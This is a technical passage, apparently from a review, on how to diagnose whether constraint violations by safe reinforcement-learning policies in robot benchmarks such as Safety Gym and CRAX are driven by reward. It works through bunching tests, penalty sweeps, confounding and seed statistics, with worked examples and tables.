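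The constrained version, SAC-Lagrangian, shows the opposite problem. Its cost was 5.4 on Point Goal and 0.4 on Ant Velocity, under a limit of 25. It could apparently have earned more return by incurring more cost, since PPO-Lagrangian used most of the allowed cost on both tasks and had a higher return, and unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit on both. In theory, $\lambda$ should have fallen until cost rose. Perhaps it was still falling when training ended, or the policy had become too cautious to rediscover the faster behaviour. Similar overcaution seems to have occurred on the hardest version of Walker Pathway, where policies trained from scratch stayed well below the limit, while those that started from an unconstrained PPO policy came closer to it.

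An average cost far below the limit could mean either that incurring more cost would not increase reward, or that training did not find a policy that earns the extra reward.

### Excess mass and jumps in density

Economists have developed tests for tax data that are also suitable for single episodes. When the tax rate rises at some income, people who would otherwise have earned slightly more have a reason to stop there, and a spike appears in the distribution of incomes. Emmanuel Saez showed in 2010 how to use the size of the spike to estimate how strongly people respond to tax rates. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which Henrik Kleven surveyed in 2016. The researcher estimates what the distribution would have looked like without the threshold, then calculates the excess mass, which is the observed number of people near the threshold minus the estimated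 number.

Suppose someone runs a policy for 1,000 episodes, and 180 of them have a total cost of 23, 24 or 25. A smooth curve fitted to the other costs puts 120 episodes in that window. The excess is 60 episodes, which is 6% of the total, or relative to the expected number,

$$\frac{180 - 120}{120} = 0.5.$$

If the 120 were exactly right, chance alone would move the count by about $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.12 \times 0.88} \approx 10$, so an excess of 60 would be almost six standard deviations. (This also assumes independent episodes. If they come from five seeds, episodes from the same seed will resemble each other and the evidence is weaker.)

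But the 120 is an estimate from a curve, and a curve with a taller peak might give 165 episodes in the same window, which would reduce the excess to 0.09. This problem is serious here because constrained training pushes the *mean* cost toward 25. If episode costs have a single, roughly symmetric peak, it will be near 25 even if the agent never responds to the limit during an episode. A curve drawn across the window from both sides would then cut off the top of an ordinary peak, and the episodes above the curve would be counted as excess.

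A test that Justin McCrary published in 2008 is less vulnerable to this. He designed it to detect people manipulating a score to get onto the right side of an eligibility cutoff. It fits a line to the density on each side of the cutoff, so that an ordinary slope doesn't look like a jump, and compares the logarithms of the two estimates at the cutoff. A smooth peak gives nearly equal values. A crude version skips the fitted lines and compares counts. If 60 episodes have a cost of 24 or 25 and 30 have a cost of 26 or 27, the log ratio is $\ln(30/60) \approx -0.69$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/60 + 1/30} \approx 0.22$. A drop that large would be hard to explain by chance, though a steep slope could account for some of it.

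*Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) calls clustering compelling evidence of *some* response, provided that the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. Sören Blomquist and co-authors showed in 2021 that the observed distribution of incomes cannot determine the strength of that response without further assumptions, because nobody observes how many people would have been just above the threshold. Huang (2026) goes further in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, constructing two different response strengths, each with its own underlying distribution, that produce exactly the same data below, at and above the threshold.

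The same ambiguity would arise with episode costs. Suppose 60 extra episodes end at a cost of 25. If 10 episodes would otherwise have ended at each cost above 25, the extra episodes must have come from costs of 26 to 31. If 20 would have ended at each cost, they must have come from costs of 26 to 28. The spike is the same size in both cases, but the first policy reduces an episode's cost by up to six units and the second by at most three.

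Economists usually can't observe the same people without the tax, but benchmark users can retrain the policy with another limit, or none. Changing or removing the limit will shift the whole distribution of costs, so users should check whether a jump moves with the limit and not just compare the heights of two spikes.

### Whole-number costs and placebo thresholds

In Safety Gym an episode's cost is a whole number, because each step costs 0 or 1, and careless binning of whole numbers can create a jump. Suppose that exactly 40 episodes end at each cost from 21 to 30, so nothing special happens at 25. With bins 2.5 wide, the bin ending at 25 contains the costs 23, 24 and 25, for a total of 120 episodes. The next bin contains only 26 and 27, for a total of 80. The histogram then drops by a third exactly at the limit. Every bin should contain the same number of possible costs, and none should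 straddle the limit. McCrary's test assumes a continuous variable, so with whole numbers it's safer to compare the counts directly. (Graded costs, which several CRAX tasks use, mostly avoid the problem.)

The task itself may also make certain totals more common. If driving straight through a hazard takes about 12 steps, episode costs will cluster near 0, 12, 24 and 36, and the cluster at 24 will look like a response to a limit of 25. Huang's model includes this background mass, and he points out that even a precisely measured spike is uninformative about behaviour if most of it would have been there without the policy change.

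Placebo thresholds help with both problems. An analyst can run the same test at every whole number from 10 to 40, where only 25 is connected to the limit. If all 31 thresholds were equally likely to have the largest drop, it would fall at 25 by luck only about 3% of the time. In the binning example, a similar drop would appear at 30, and in the hazard example, piles would appear at 12 and 36. A better placebo is to test for a jump at 25 in policies trained with a limit of 40.

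A standard confidence interval can mislead when counts are small. Huang shows that it shrinks to a single point if no one in the sample responded to the threshold, so the estimate looks certain when the data are least informative. He uses exact binomial probabilities instead, which would also suit a test with only a few episodes near the limit.

### Why episode costs should pass the limit smoothly

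An ordinary policy chooses each action from what the robot currently senses. If the running cost isn't among its inputs, the policy acts the same way in the same situation whether the episode's cost so far is 5 or 25. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) make this point about constrained policies in general. They write in *Sauté RL* that the actions should intuitively depend on the safety constraint, but don't.

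This implies that episode costs should have no sharp edge at 25. Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode in which each step costs 0 or 1, and let $q_k$ be the probability that an episode which has reached cost $k$ goes on to incur more. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(C = k) = \mathbb{P}(C \ge k)\,(1 - q_k),$$

so a spike at 25 requires $q_{25}$ to be much lower than $q_{24}$ and $q_{26}$. Now consider the moment when the robot incurs its $k$-th unit of cost. The probability of further cost depends on where the robot is, how it is moving and how much time is left. It doesn't depend on $k$ itself, because neither the physics nor the policy uses that number. So $q_k$ can only change with $k$ if the robot's typical situation does, and that should normally change gradually from the 24th unsafe step to the 26th. Tasks with a fixed number of unsafe steps per hazard are an exception, but their spikes would not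 follow the limit.

Suppose, for example, that $q_k = 25/26$ for every $k$. The average cost is then 25. About 1.5% of episodes have a cost of 24, 1.4% have a cost of 25 and 1.4% have a cost of 26, so costs do not cluster at the limit of 25. The policy satisfies the limit on average cost, but 36% of episodes exceed 25.

The policy also has no incentive to stop at 25, because a Lagrangian method applies the same penalty $\lambda$ to the 26th unit of cost as to the 25th. This would be true even if the policy received its running cost as an input.

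The argument depends on what the policy receives as input. Tomilin and colleagues list CRAX's observations as joint positions and velocities, with lidar and compass readings for the point robot, contact forces for Ant, and body inertias and actuator forces for the humanoid. The list doesn't include running cost, but a policy with memory could count its own unsafe steps, and the surroundings may retain a trace of them (for example, if each collision knocks over an object that the robot can still detect). If a memoryless policy with no such trace produced a sharp edge at 25, it would be more reasonable to suspect the binning or the task than the policy.

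### Policies that observe their remaining budget

Sauté RL supplies both the information and the incentive. It adds the remaining budget $z_t$ to the policy's inputs. Without discounting, $z_0 = d$ and

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t.$$

While $z_t$ is at least zero, the policy gets the usual reward. Once $z_t$ is negative, the policy gets a fixed penalty instead at every remaining step. A well-trained policy can therefore take risks early in an episode and become careful as the budget runs out.

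If the policy from the illustration above behaved as before up to a cost of 25 and then avoided all further cost, the 37.5% of episodes that used to cost 25 or more would now cost exactly 25. This would create a hard edge in the episode costs, and the average cost would fall from 25 to about 15.6. More generally, an average of 25 means that some episodes cost more than 25, unless every episode costs exactly 25. A hard edge at the limit therefore usually goes with an average below the limit.

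Once an episode exceeds its cost budget of 25, the fixed penalty is the same whatever the robot does, so nothing in the objective discourages further cost. We would expect many episodes at or just below 25, few just above it, and some scattered far above it. Economists look for a similar gap, called missing mass, above thresholds where the total tax bill jumps.

Policies that receive their budget as an input often still exceed it. In CRAX, the PPO version of Sauté RL kept its average cost below 25 in only 6 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues found that it behaved much like unconstrained PPO on all but two tasks.

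Randomness is part of the difficulty. Brahmanage and Kumar, in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), restrict a policy to actions whose lowest achievable future cost fits the remaining budget. They prove that tracking the exact budget guarantees safety when everything is deterministic. The guarantee fails with random transitions, which can put the robot in a state where even the safest behaviour is expected to cost more than what remains. Their alternative adjusts the budget after each step according to the expected future cost. It guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit, but individual episodes can exceed it. Across three groups of benchmark tasks, average costs ended at 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. These results fit the expectation that such policies finish below the limit, though the method's restriction can also be stricter than the original constraint.

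Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) measured costs in single episodes in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks that adapt to an unfamiliar task from the record of their own earlier attempts, without changing their weights. Each network received its remaining budget at every step. Safe AD relies on what it learned from example histories, while A-Lag adds a multiplier that rises after an episode exceeds its budget. The table gives the share of test episodes that went over budget and the average overshoot in those episodes, calculated by dividing the reported excess by that share.

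| Task | Budget range | Safe AD: over budget | Safe AD: overshoot | A-Lag: over budget | A-Lag: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid world) | 1–15 | 22.9% | 2.6 | 18.0% | 2.2 |
| PointGoal | 10–50 | 13.9% | 30 | 13.7% | 28 |
| CarGoal | 10–50 | 20.7% | 28 | 16.4% | 24 |
| HalfCheetah | 0–15 | 12.3% | 20 | 15.8% | 13 |
| Ant | 0–15 | 35.6% | 6 | 18.4% | 12 |

A policy that targeted its budget and made small errors would overshoot by one or two units, and only the DarkRoom overshoots are close to that. In HalfCheetah, Safe AD's overshoots averaged 20 even though no budget was above 15. Some overshooting is unavoidable because the hazards or speed limits in these tasks are hidden until the robot runs into them. Hand-built teachers generated the training histories, and even the better one, which planned around the remaining budget, exceeded its budget in 5% to 13% of episodes.

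Average cost would have hidden much of the difference in how often and how far the two methods exceeded their budgets. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD (3.6 against 3.7) but exceeded its budget more often. In Ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so the total excess was nearly the same.

A designer can also limit the probability of a costly episode directly. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed a limit $\ell$, and their policy's inputs include the accumulated cost. Their method uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using only the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. For a mean below the limit,

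$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}.$$

For the right-hand side to be at most 0.02, the mean must be at least $\sqrt{49} = 7$ standard deviations below $\ell$. With the mean that far below the limit, one would not expect average costs to cluster at the limit.

Averaged over 30 seeds, the share of episodes that exceeded the limit was 0.2% on a task where a four-legged robot must save energy, 1.1% on a version of PointGoal, and 1.6% on a frozen-lake grid. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the same limits in 69%, 51% and 31% of episodes. On the frozen lake, where costs are whole numbers, Tangri and Calliess set the limit at 5.5, so no episode's cost could equal it.

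Their results also show how badly a normal distribution can fit the costs. The limit was about six standard deviations above the mean on the energy task and about five on PointGoal. A normal distribution would put roughly one episode in a billion above the limit on the energy task and a few in ten million on PointGoal. The real rates were 2 in 1,000 and 11 in 1,000. Someone who used a normal distribution as the noise baseline would conclude that nearly all of these violations needed a special explanation, when the distribution of costs may simply have a long tail.

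## What does it show when violations rise with reward?

Violations can rise with reward across different policies, across checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during one training run), or across episodes of a single finished policy. A rise across policies can show that violations bring reward in a task, if the policies are about equally skilled. A rise across checkpoints may only mean that reward and violations both changed with the multiplier or with the robot's growing skill. A rise across episodes can show that a policy earns more when it violates constraints, if the episodes were equally difficult. None of these correlations alone can show that training favoured the violations because they earned reward. The best test is to change how much reward a violation brings and retrain.

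### Policies trained with different penalties

Spoor and colleagues varied only the constant multiplier and the seed in the sweep behind their frontiers, so it allows a clean comparison across policies. As the multiplier rose, cost fell on all eight tasks and return fell steadily on six. On Push and Hopper, return rose slightly over small ranges of the multiplier, possibly because of smoothing across seeds whose results varied a lot.

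The fall in return matters as much as the fall in cost. If a policy crosses hazards only because nothing discourages it, even a tiny penalty would remove the crossings without reducing return. If return drops along with cost, at least some of the violations were probably increasing reward, unless the penalty was so large that it prevented learning.

*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of first-person game tasks, has a similar result. It compares penalties of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 per unit of cost and reports that lowering cost required giving up reward. On the easiest level of one task, though, the penalized policy had almost no cost and the highest reward of any method within the limit. The methods that were free to incur more cost evidently didn't gain reward by doing so.

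A steeper frontier between reward and cost predicts more pressure to exceed the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues found that the slope on Circle was steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On Button, the slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, it was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

Hopper's curve can't be the true frontier, because the true frontier is concave. Randomizing between a policy with a cost of 25 and one with a very high cost would earn more reward than the policies with costs around 300, at the same average cost. Either training missed better policies in that range or averaging over seeds distorted the curve, so I would treat any single estimated slope as approximate.

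The constrained runs from the same study give a rough check. For each task, the table shows the difference in the gradient rule's return between two limits (10 and 25 for the first four tasks, 25 and 400 for the others), divided by the difference in measured cost.

| Task | Return at lower limit | Return at higher limit | Extra return per unit of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.4 | 41.8 | −0.06 |
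| Goal | 6.6 | 22.8 | 0.98 |
| Button | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.27 |
| Push | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| Hopper | 1,683 | 1,683 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 3,128 | 3,400 | 0.76 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,746 | 2,940 | 0.66 |
| Ant | 3,387 | 2,727 | −2.23 |

Goal and Walker2d have similar slopes, but the return more than triples with the extra cost on Goal and rises by only 9% on Walker2d. Slopes are therefore easier to compare across tasks when expressed as a share of the return.

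The negative slopes must come from imperfect training, since loosening a limit never lowers the best achievable return. On Ant, returns at the higher limit had a standard deviation of 1,055 across seeds, so some runs must have gone badly. Runs with a constant multiplier on the same task averaged a return of 4,023 at a cost of 506, which suggests that higher cost does allow higher reward there. A negative correlation across policies is therefore weak evidence against an incentive to violate the constraint.

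### Policies trained with different methods

Comparing methods is riskier, because they differ in skill as well as in how they treat cost. In the plotted episode of the CRAX hazard arena, PPO reached 33 goals and CRPO reached 31. On average, PPO earned 3.4 more reward than CRPO and incurred 75.6 more cost, or about 0.045 extra reward per unit of extra cost.

Even that small figure is probably too high. FOCOPS had already matched PPO's reward with a quarter of the cost. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the cap on policy updates, three other constrained methods also caught up, with rewards of 37.2 to 37.4 at costs of about 25. So most of CRPO's deficit looks like a difference in training rather than the price of safety. (Plain PPO might also improve with a tighter cap, so crossing hazards could still bring some reward.)

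Tomilin and colleagues plotted a second pair of episodes, from the hardest level of Circle, where the incentive is much clearer. The robot gets the most reward for circling at a target radius, but that circle extends beyond the arena's boundary, and every step outside adds cost. PPO stayed on the target circle, outside the boundary, for the whole episode, while CRPO drove a tighter loop inside it. PPO's average reward was 127.5 with a cost of 99.4, and CRPO's was 67.4 with a cost of 25.3. No method with a cost below 30 earned more reward than CRPO. PPO gained about 0.81 more reward than CRPO for each additional unit of cost.

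The two pairs of trajectories look alike because in each pair one robot ignores the unsafe areas and the other avoids them. We can tell whether the shortcut earns a lot of extra reward or almost none only if we know how much reward a safe robot can earn.

Differences in skill can also hide the relationship completely. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares seven offline methods, which learn from recorded episodes instead of acting in the simulator. When each method's results are averaged over 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the correlation between reward and cost is about −0.03. On another task, BallRun, one method had five times the allowed cost and the lowest reward of all seven, so an incentive can't explain its violation.

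### Altering what a safe policy senses

Researchers can also look for an incentive to violate constraints in policies that rarely do so. Liu and colleagues, who defined tempting policies, started with PPO-Lagrangian policies whose costs were close to zero. They left the policies and the simulator unchanged but slightly altered what the robots sensed, in ways chosen to increase reward. In the Run tasks, a robot is rewarded for running fast but incurs cost for speeding or leaving its lane. In the Circle tasks, the most rewarding circle again lies partly outside the safe region.

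As a control, the last column of the table gives the cost after alterations of the same maximum size designed to change the robot's actions in risky situations, not to increase reward. All values are averages over five seeds with 50 episodes each.

| Task | Reward, before → after | Cost, before → after | Cost in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184 | 3.7 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 79 | 1.8 |
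| Ant-Run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 | 2.5 |
| Car-Circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 | 21.9 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 | 29.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 | 5.3 |

Cost rose on all six tasks when the alterations were meant to increase reward. On every task except Drone-Circle, it rose far more than in the control, so a general sensitivity to disturbance can't explain most of the increase on those five.

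Reward rose on four tasks, most clearly on Car-Run. The gains on Drone-Run and Ant-Run were smaller than the standard deviation of the altered results. Reward fell sharply on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, perhaps because the alterations relied on a learned estimate of future reward, which may be wrong in situations the robot rarely encountered in training.

On Car-Run, at least, a policy with more reward and a very high cost seems to lie close to the safe one, because a small change in what the robot sensed was enough to raise both. This suggests an incentive to violate the constraint, but training still produced a policy that forgoes the extra reward, with a cost of only 0.2 before the alterations.

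### Recorded episodes

Researchers who build offline datasets often plot each episode's total reward against its total cost. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this for five tasks. It compares the highest reward among episodes with a cost of at most 10 to the highest among episodes with a cost of at least 10. The higher-cost group had the higher maximum on every task, by 28% of the dataset's highest reward on Drone-Run, 21% on Drone-Circle, 6% on Car-Circle, 4% on Ant-Run and 0.5% on Car-Run.

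Most of the extra reward from altered observations may lie beyond the range of the data, which would reconcile the 11% gain with the tiny gap on Car-Run. The training runs that produced the dataset had cost limits of 80 or less, whereas the altered policy reached a cost of 184.

The correlation across all the points in a plot of violations against reward is hard to interpret because it depends on how the data were collected. For their 38 datasets, Liu and colleagues trained several methods while raising or lowering the cost limit, merged the episodes, and removed many from the crowded parts of the plot. A different mix of methods and limits would have produced a different correlation.

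The upper edge of the plot depends less on the mix, but a single lucky episode can determine it. The Constrained Decision Transformer paper points out that a favourable starting position can lead to high reward with low cost. The number of episodes also matters, because the best of 500 noisy episodes will usually have a higher reward than the best of five, even if both sets have the same average.

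The same paper includes an experiment that comes close to a causal test. Liu and colleagues took the Ant-Run and Drone-Run data and removed the episodes that exceeded the cost limit and had more reward than the episodes exactly at the limit. They then trained three standard offline methods, which ignore cost, on the full and the reduced data. The table gives the average cost over both tasks as a multiple of the limit.

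| Method | Cost with full data | Cost with reduced data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 3.58 | 0.97 |
| BCQ | 4.20 | 0.85 |
| BEAR | 1.08 | 0.28 |

All three averages fell below the limit, though two of the six individual results stayed slightly above it. One would expect this if the methods had violated the limit because the most rewarding episodes did. But removing those episodes also left fewer costly episodes to learn from, so a method that copied the data without regard to reward might also have violated the limit less often. Training such a method on both versions of the data would show how much of the drop is due to reward.

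### Checkpoints of one run

Within a training run, changes in the multiplier can make reward and cost rise and fall together. In Stooke and colleagues' Doggo button-pressing runs, return oscillated along with cost under the gradient rule. The two-route example is an extreme case, with a correlation of exactly 1, because its checkpoints switch between the fast route and the slow one.

Such oscillations are decent evidence that violating the constraint increases reward, because they act as a small penalty sweep within one run. But neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so a run with 400 checkpoints and five complete cycles provides something like five or ten independent comparisons. A significance test that assumes 400 would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

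Growing skill is a more serious problem. A robot that is learning to move covers more ground, which can raise both its reward and its cost even if crossing hazards never helps it earn reward. Skill can also reduce violations, as it did when PPO learned to balance in the cart-pole task. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that the early violations on Push and Circle occur because an agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

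Comparing whole training curves between methods doesn't show whether violations increase reward either. Among the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked on the easiest levels, P3O learned fastest on average, and it exceeded the limit the most on every task with violations except Circle. P3O starts with a weak penalty on cost and strengthens it by 10% at a time. That could explain both the fast learning and the violations, even if the violations themselves added no reward.

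One can reduce the effect of skill by waiting until reward has levelled off and then comparing only the changes from one checkpoint to the next.

### Episodes of one policy

A fixed policy has constant skill, but its episodes can still differ in difficulty when the layout changes from one episode to the next, as in Safety Gym.

Suppose there are two layouts, and that a shortcut through hazards adds 2 reward and 20 cost in each:

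| Layout | Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Detour | 20 | 10 |
| Easy | Shortcut | 22 | 30 |
| Hard | Detour | 8 | 30 |
| Hard | Shortcut | 10 | 50 |

If the four cases are equally common, the correlation between reward and cost is about −0.58. Someone looking only at the pooled episodes would conclude that violations go with poor performance, even though every shortcut increases reward.

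The covariance of reward $R$ and cost $C$ has one part from differences within layouts and another from differences between them:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R,C)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(R,C\mid \text{layout})\big]}_{10}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid \text{layout}],\,\mathbb{E}[C\mid \text{layout}]\big)}_{-60}=-50.$$

The incentive appears only in the first part. In this example, the effect of difficulty is six times as large and has the opposite sign.

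PPO's results on CRAX's Push task show the same pattern, with difficulty levels in place of layouts. From the easiest level to the hardest, average reward fell from 64.5 to 54.6 to 49.5, while cost rose from 228 to 368 to 461. But on both harder levels, PPO got more reward than the best constrained method, FOCOPS, which got about 41 with a cost below 25. On the easiest level, FOCOPS matched PPO's reward. So higher cost goes with lower reward when we compare PPO across levels, but with higher reward when we compare the two methods on either of the harder levels.

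Confounding by episode length can also create a positive correlation. In CRAX, an episode ends early if a walking robot falls. Suppose a robot gets 1 reward per step and exceeds the speed limit by accident on 2% of steps. An episode that ends after 250 steps has a reward of 250 and a cost of about 5, while a full 1,000-step episode has a reward of 1,000 and a cost of about 20. Reward and cost rise together, but speeding adds no reward. Comparing only episodes of the same length avoids this.

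Running the policy many times on the same layout controls for differences in difficulty. Because its actions are random, the policy may go through a hazard in some attempts and around it in others. In the example, subtracting each layout's averages from its results gives a correlation of 1 and a slope of 0.1, which is exactly the reward the shortcut adds per unit of cost.

This doesn't remove every confounder. A robot that skids into a hazard may lose time recovering, so accidental crossings could lower reward while planned ones raise it. If both are common, the average difference might be close to zero.

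### Changing the reward for a violation

Even a perfect comparison of episodes shows only that crossings earn reward, not that training made them more frequent for that reason. To test whether it did, one can change the reward a crossing earns, retrain the policy, and see whether the number of crossings changes.

Scaling all the rewards doesn't work, because it rescales the Lagrange multiplier but not the best constrained policy. Stooke and colleagues tried factors of 0.1, 1 and 10 on a Safety Gym task. The three versions at first learned quite differently, because the multiplier took longer to reach a larger value. Once they rebalanced the reward and cost signals, the learning curves were nearly identical.

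Some methods build in a similar correction. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots to act on images and verbal instructions, normalizes reward and cost separately before combining them, so scaling the rewards should have almost no effect. With a constant multiplier, scaling the rewards by 10 would have the same effect on the best policy as dividing the multiplier by 10, so varying the reward scale would amount to another penalty sweep.

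Removing the reward entirely is no better. Nothing would train the robot to drive towards its goals, so it might stop crossing hazards simply because it no longer goes anywhere.

A more informative test subtracts a small amount from the reward on each hazard step and changes nothing else. In the layout example, the shortcut earns 2 reward for 20 units of cost, or 0.1 per unit. If PPO is retrained with deductions of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 per unit, optimized crossings should mostly survive the first two and disappear at 0.15. If PPO crosses hazards only because nothing discourages it, even 0.01 should eventually remove most of the crossings. If the crossings continue at 0.5, the robot probably can't avoid them, because of noise or a lack of skill. Real shortcuts differ in value, so the decline would be more gradual, but it should still happen when the deduction is close to what the crossings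 earn per unit of cost.

This requires more care with a constrained method, because the multiplier can cancel the deduction. If the deduction is $k$ per unit of cost, training uses

$$(r_t - k c_t) - \lambda c_t = r_t - (k+\lambda)\,c_t,$$

so $\lambda$ can fall by $k$ and leave the policy unchanged. In the two-route example, a deduction of 0.1 reduces the returns to 6 for the fast route and 5 for the slow one. The multiplier settles at 1/30 instead of 4/30, and the robot still takes the fast route half the time. Only a deduction above 4/30 would make it stop. An experimenter who tried 0.1 and saw no change might wrongly conclude that reward had nothing to do with the crossings.

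One solution is to freeze the multiplier at its final value before changing the reward. Another is to apply the deduction to only half of the hazards and make those hazards distinguishable to the robot, for instance by colour. The multiplier weights every unit of cost equally, so it can't cancel a deduction that applies only to some hazards. If reward drives the crossings, they should shift towards the hazards without a deduction, even if the average cost stays at the limit.

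## What does it show when violations recur across random seeds?

If a method exceeds its cost limit with all ten seeds, the cause is almost certainly something the runs share. It could be the extra reward available from exceeding the limit, a flaw in the method, or a limit that no policy can meet. Recurrence is therefore good evidence against bad luck in a single run, but much weaker evidence that the reward encouraged the violations. Even ruling out luck takes more seeds than many papers use, because constrained training leaves policies so close to the limit that small measurement errors can put them on either side of it.

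### What a seed changes and what it leaves fixed

A seed determines the network's initial weights, the layouts the robot encounters, and the random draws that select actions from the policy's probabilities. If a method learns from small batches of stored experience, the seed also determines the order of the data. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that graphics processors can give slightly different results even with the same seed.

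All seeds share the reward, the cost function, the limit, the algorithm and its settings, the network size and the simulator. Any of these could cause a recurring violation. Violating the limit might increase the reward, the algorithm might underestimate cost, or the network might be too small to steer precisely. A bug in the cost function would also recur with every seed.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, shows how easily a recurring pattern can suggest the wrong cause. In a task that required finding and picking up a red ball in a small grid world within 32 steps, a network with memory succeeded in 84% of test episodes and one without memory in 59%. The network with memory was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, so chance couldn't explain the gap. The natural explanation was that it remembered what it had seen, but a network with memory can also count steps, which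 helps because the reward shrinks over time. In a second set of runs, giving the memoryless network the current time step raised its success rate from 62% to 91%, compared with 95% for the network with memory. The 30 seeds showed that the gap was real, but finding its cause required changing something the runs had in common.

Tangri and Calliess tested different algorithms on the same energy-saving task, where at most 2% of episodes may exceed a set cost. The table shows their results with 30 seeds. CPO directly limits the share of episodes that exceed the set cost, while CVaR-CPO and CPPO limit the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. Canary, which Tangri and Calliess developed, is based on Cantelli's inequality.

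| Method | Seeds that met the limit | Episodes over the set cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% | 0.2% | 81 |
| CPO | 0% | 3.0% | 203 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0% | 3.8% | 123 |
| CPPO | 3% | 4.8% | 48 |
| PPO | 0% | 69.4% | 1,321 |

Four of the methods violated the limit on at least 29 of 30 seeds, while Canary never did, so the task doesn't force a violation. An incentive to violate the limit for higher returns may explain some of the pattern, because PPO, CPO and CVaR-CPO all had higher returns than Canary. It's a poor explanation for CPPO, which violated the limit on 29 seeds and had a lower return than Canary.

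### Coin tosses at the limit

A well-trained policy may have a true average cost exactly at the limit $d$, but as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, researchers can only estimate that average from a finite number of episodes. If the estimates scatter evenly around $d$, about half will be above it, and those will make the policy seem to violate a limit it meets.

If every policy's true cost is exactly at the limit, each seed has an independent 50% chance of appearing to violate it. The probability that three out of three seeds appear to violate the limit is $(1/2)^3 = 12.5\%$, and for ten out of ten it is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Three seeds are especially weak evidence when a benchmark has many tasks. Ray and colleagues ran three seeds on each of Safety Gym's 18 environments. If every policy had a true cost of exactly 25, the limit, all three seeds would appear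 to violate it in about two environments on average, and in at least one environment with a probability of 91%.

The probability for each seed can differ from one half if a few episodes have very high costs. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in 90% of episodes and 160 in the rest, for a true average of 25. The average over a five-episode test exceeds 25 only if the test includes a high-cost episode, which happens 41% of the time. Longer tests bring the probability closer to one half.

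All ten seeds can also exceed the cost limit when the excess is very small, so the number of violating seeds doesn't show how large the violation is. If the true cost is 26 for every seed and the measured averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, each seed has a 98% chance of exceeding the limit of 25, and all ten will do so 79% of the time. The violation is real, but it amounts to one extra unsafe step per episode.

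One can also ask how likely a new seed is to violate the limit. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) answers a similar question about training success with Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. When all $n$ seeds agree, the 95% interval runs from

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}$$

to 1. Three violations out of three are compatible with any probability from 44% to 100%. For ten out of ten the range is 72% to 100%, and for fifty out of fifty it is 93% to 100%.

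### Three results with a limit of 25

Averages contain more information than counts. In their study of multipliers, Spoor and colleagues report three average costs for the Goal task with a limit of 25, each from ten seeds. All three exceed the limit. If the printed spread $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds, the usual test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{C} - d}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost and $n = 10$. It measures the excess in units of its own standard error.

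| Multiplier | Cost | $t$ | 95% interval | Chance of a $t$ this high at a true cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25.48 ± 1.82 | 0.8 | 24.2 to 26.8 | 21% |
| Gradient rule | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 2.9 | 25.1 to 25.9 | 0.8% |
| PID rule | 30.84 ± 1.98 | 9.3 | 29.4 to 32.3 | 0.0003% |

The constant multiplier and the gradient rule have almost the same excess, but the gradient rule's results vary much less across seeds, so chance is a less likely explanation for its excess. That excess is still only half an unsafe step per episode.

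These are three of the study's 48 average costs. If all 48 true costs were exactly at their limits and the results were independent, the chance of at least one $t$ of 2.9 or more would be about one in three. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for such multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual 5% threshold by 48, which raises the required $t$ from about 1.8 to 4.3.

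Across the whole table, 18 of the 48 average costs are above their limits. Eight of these have a $t$ above 1.8, but only two exceed 4.3. Both come from the PID rule on the Goal task, with $t = 9.3$ at a limit of 25 and $t = 26$ at a limit of 10. The other 16 could come from policies whose true average costs are at their limits, with noise explaining the excess, although the test can't show that they do.

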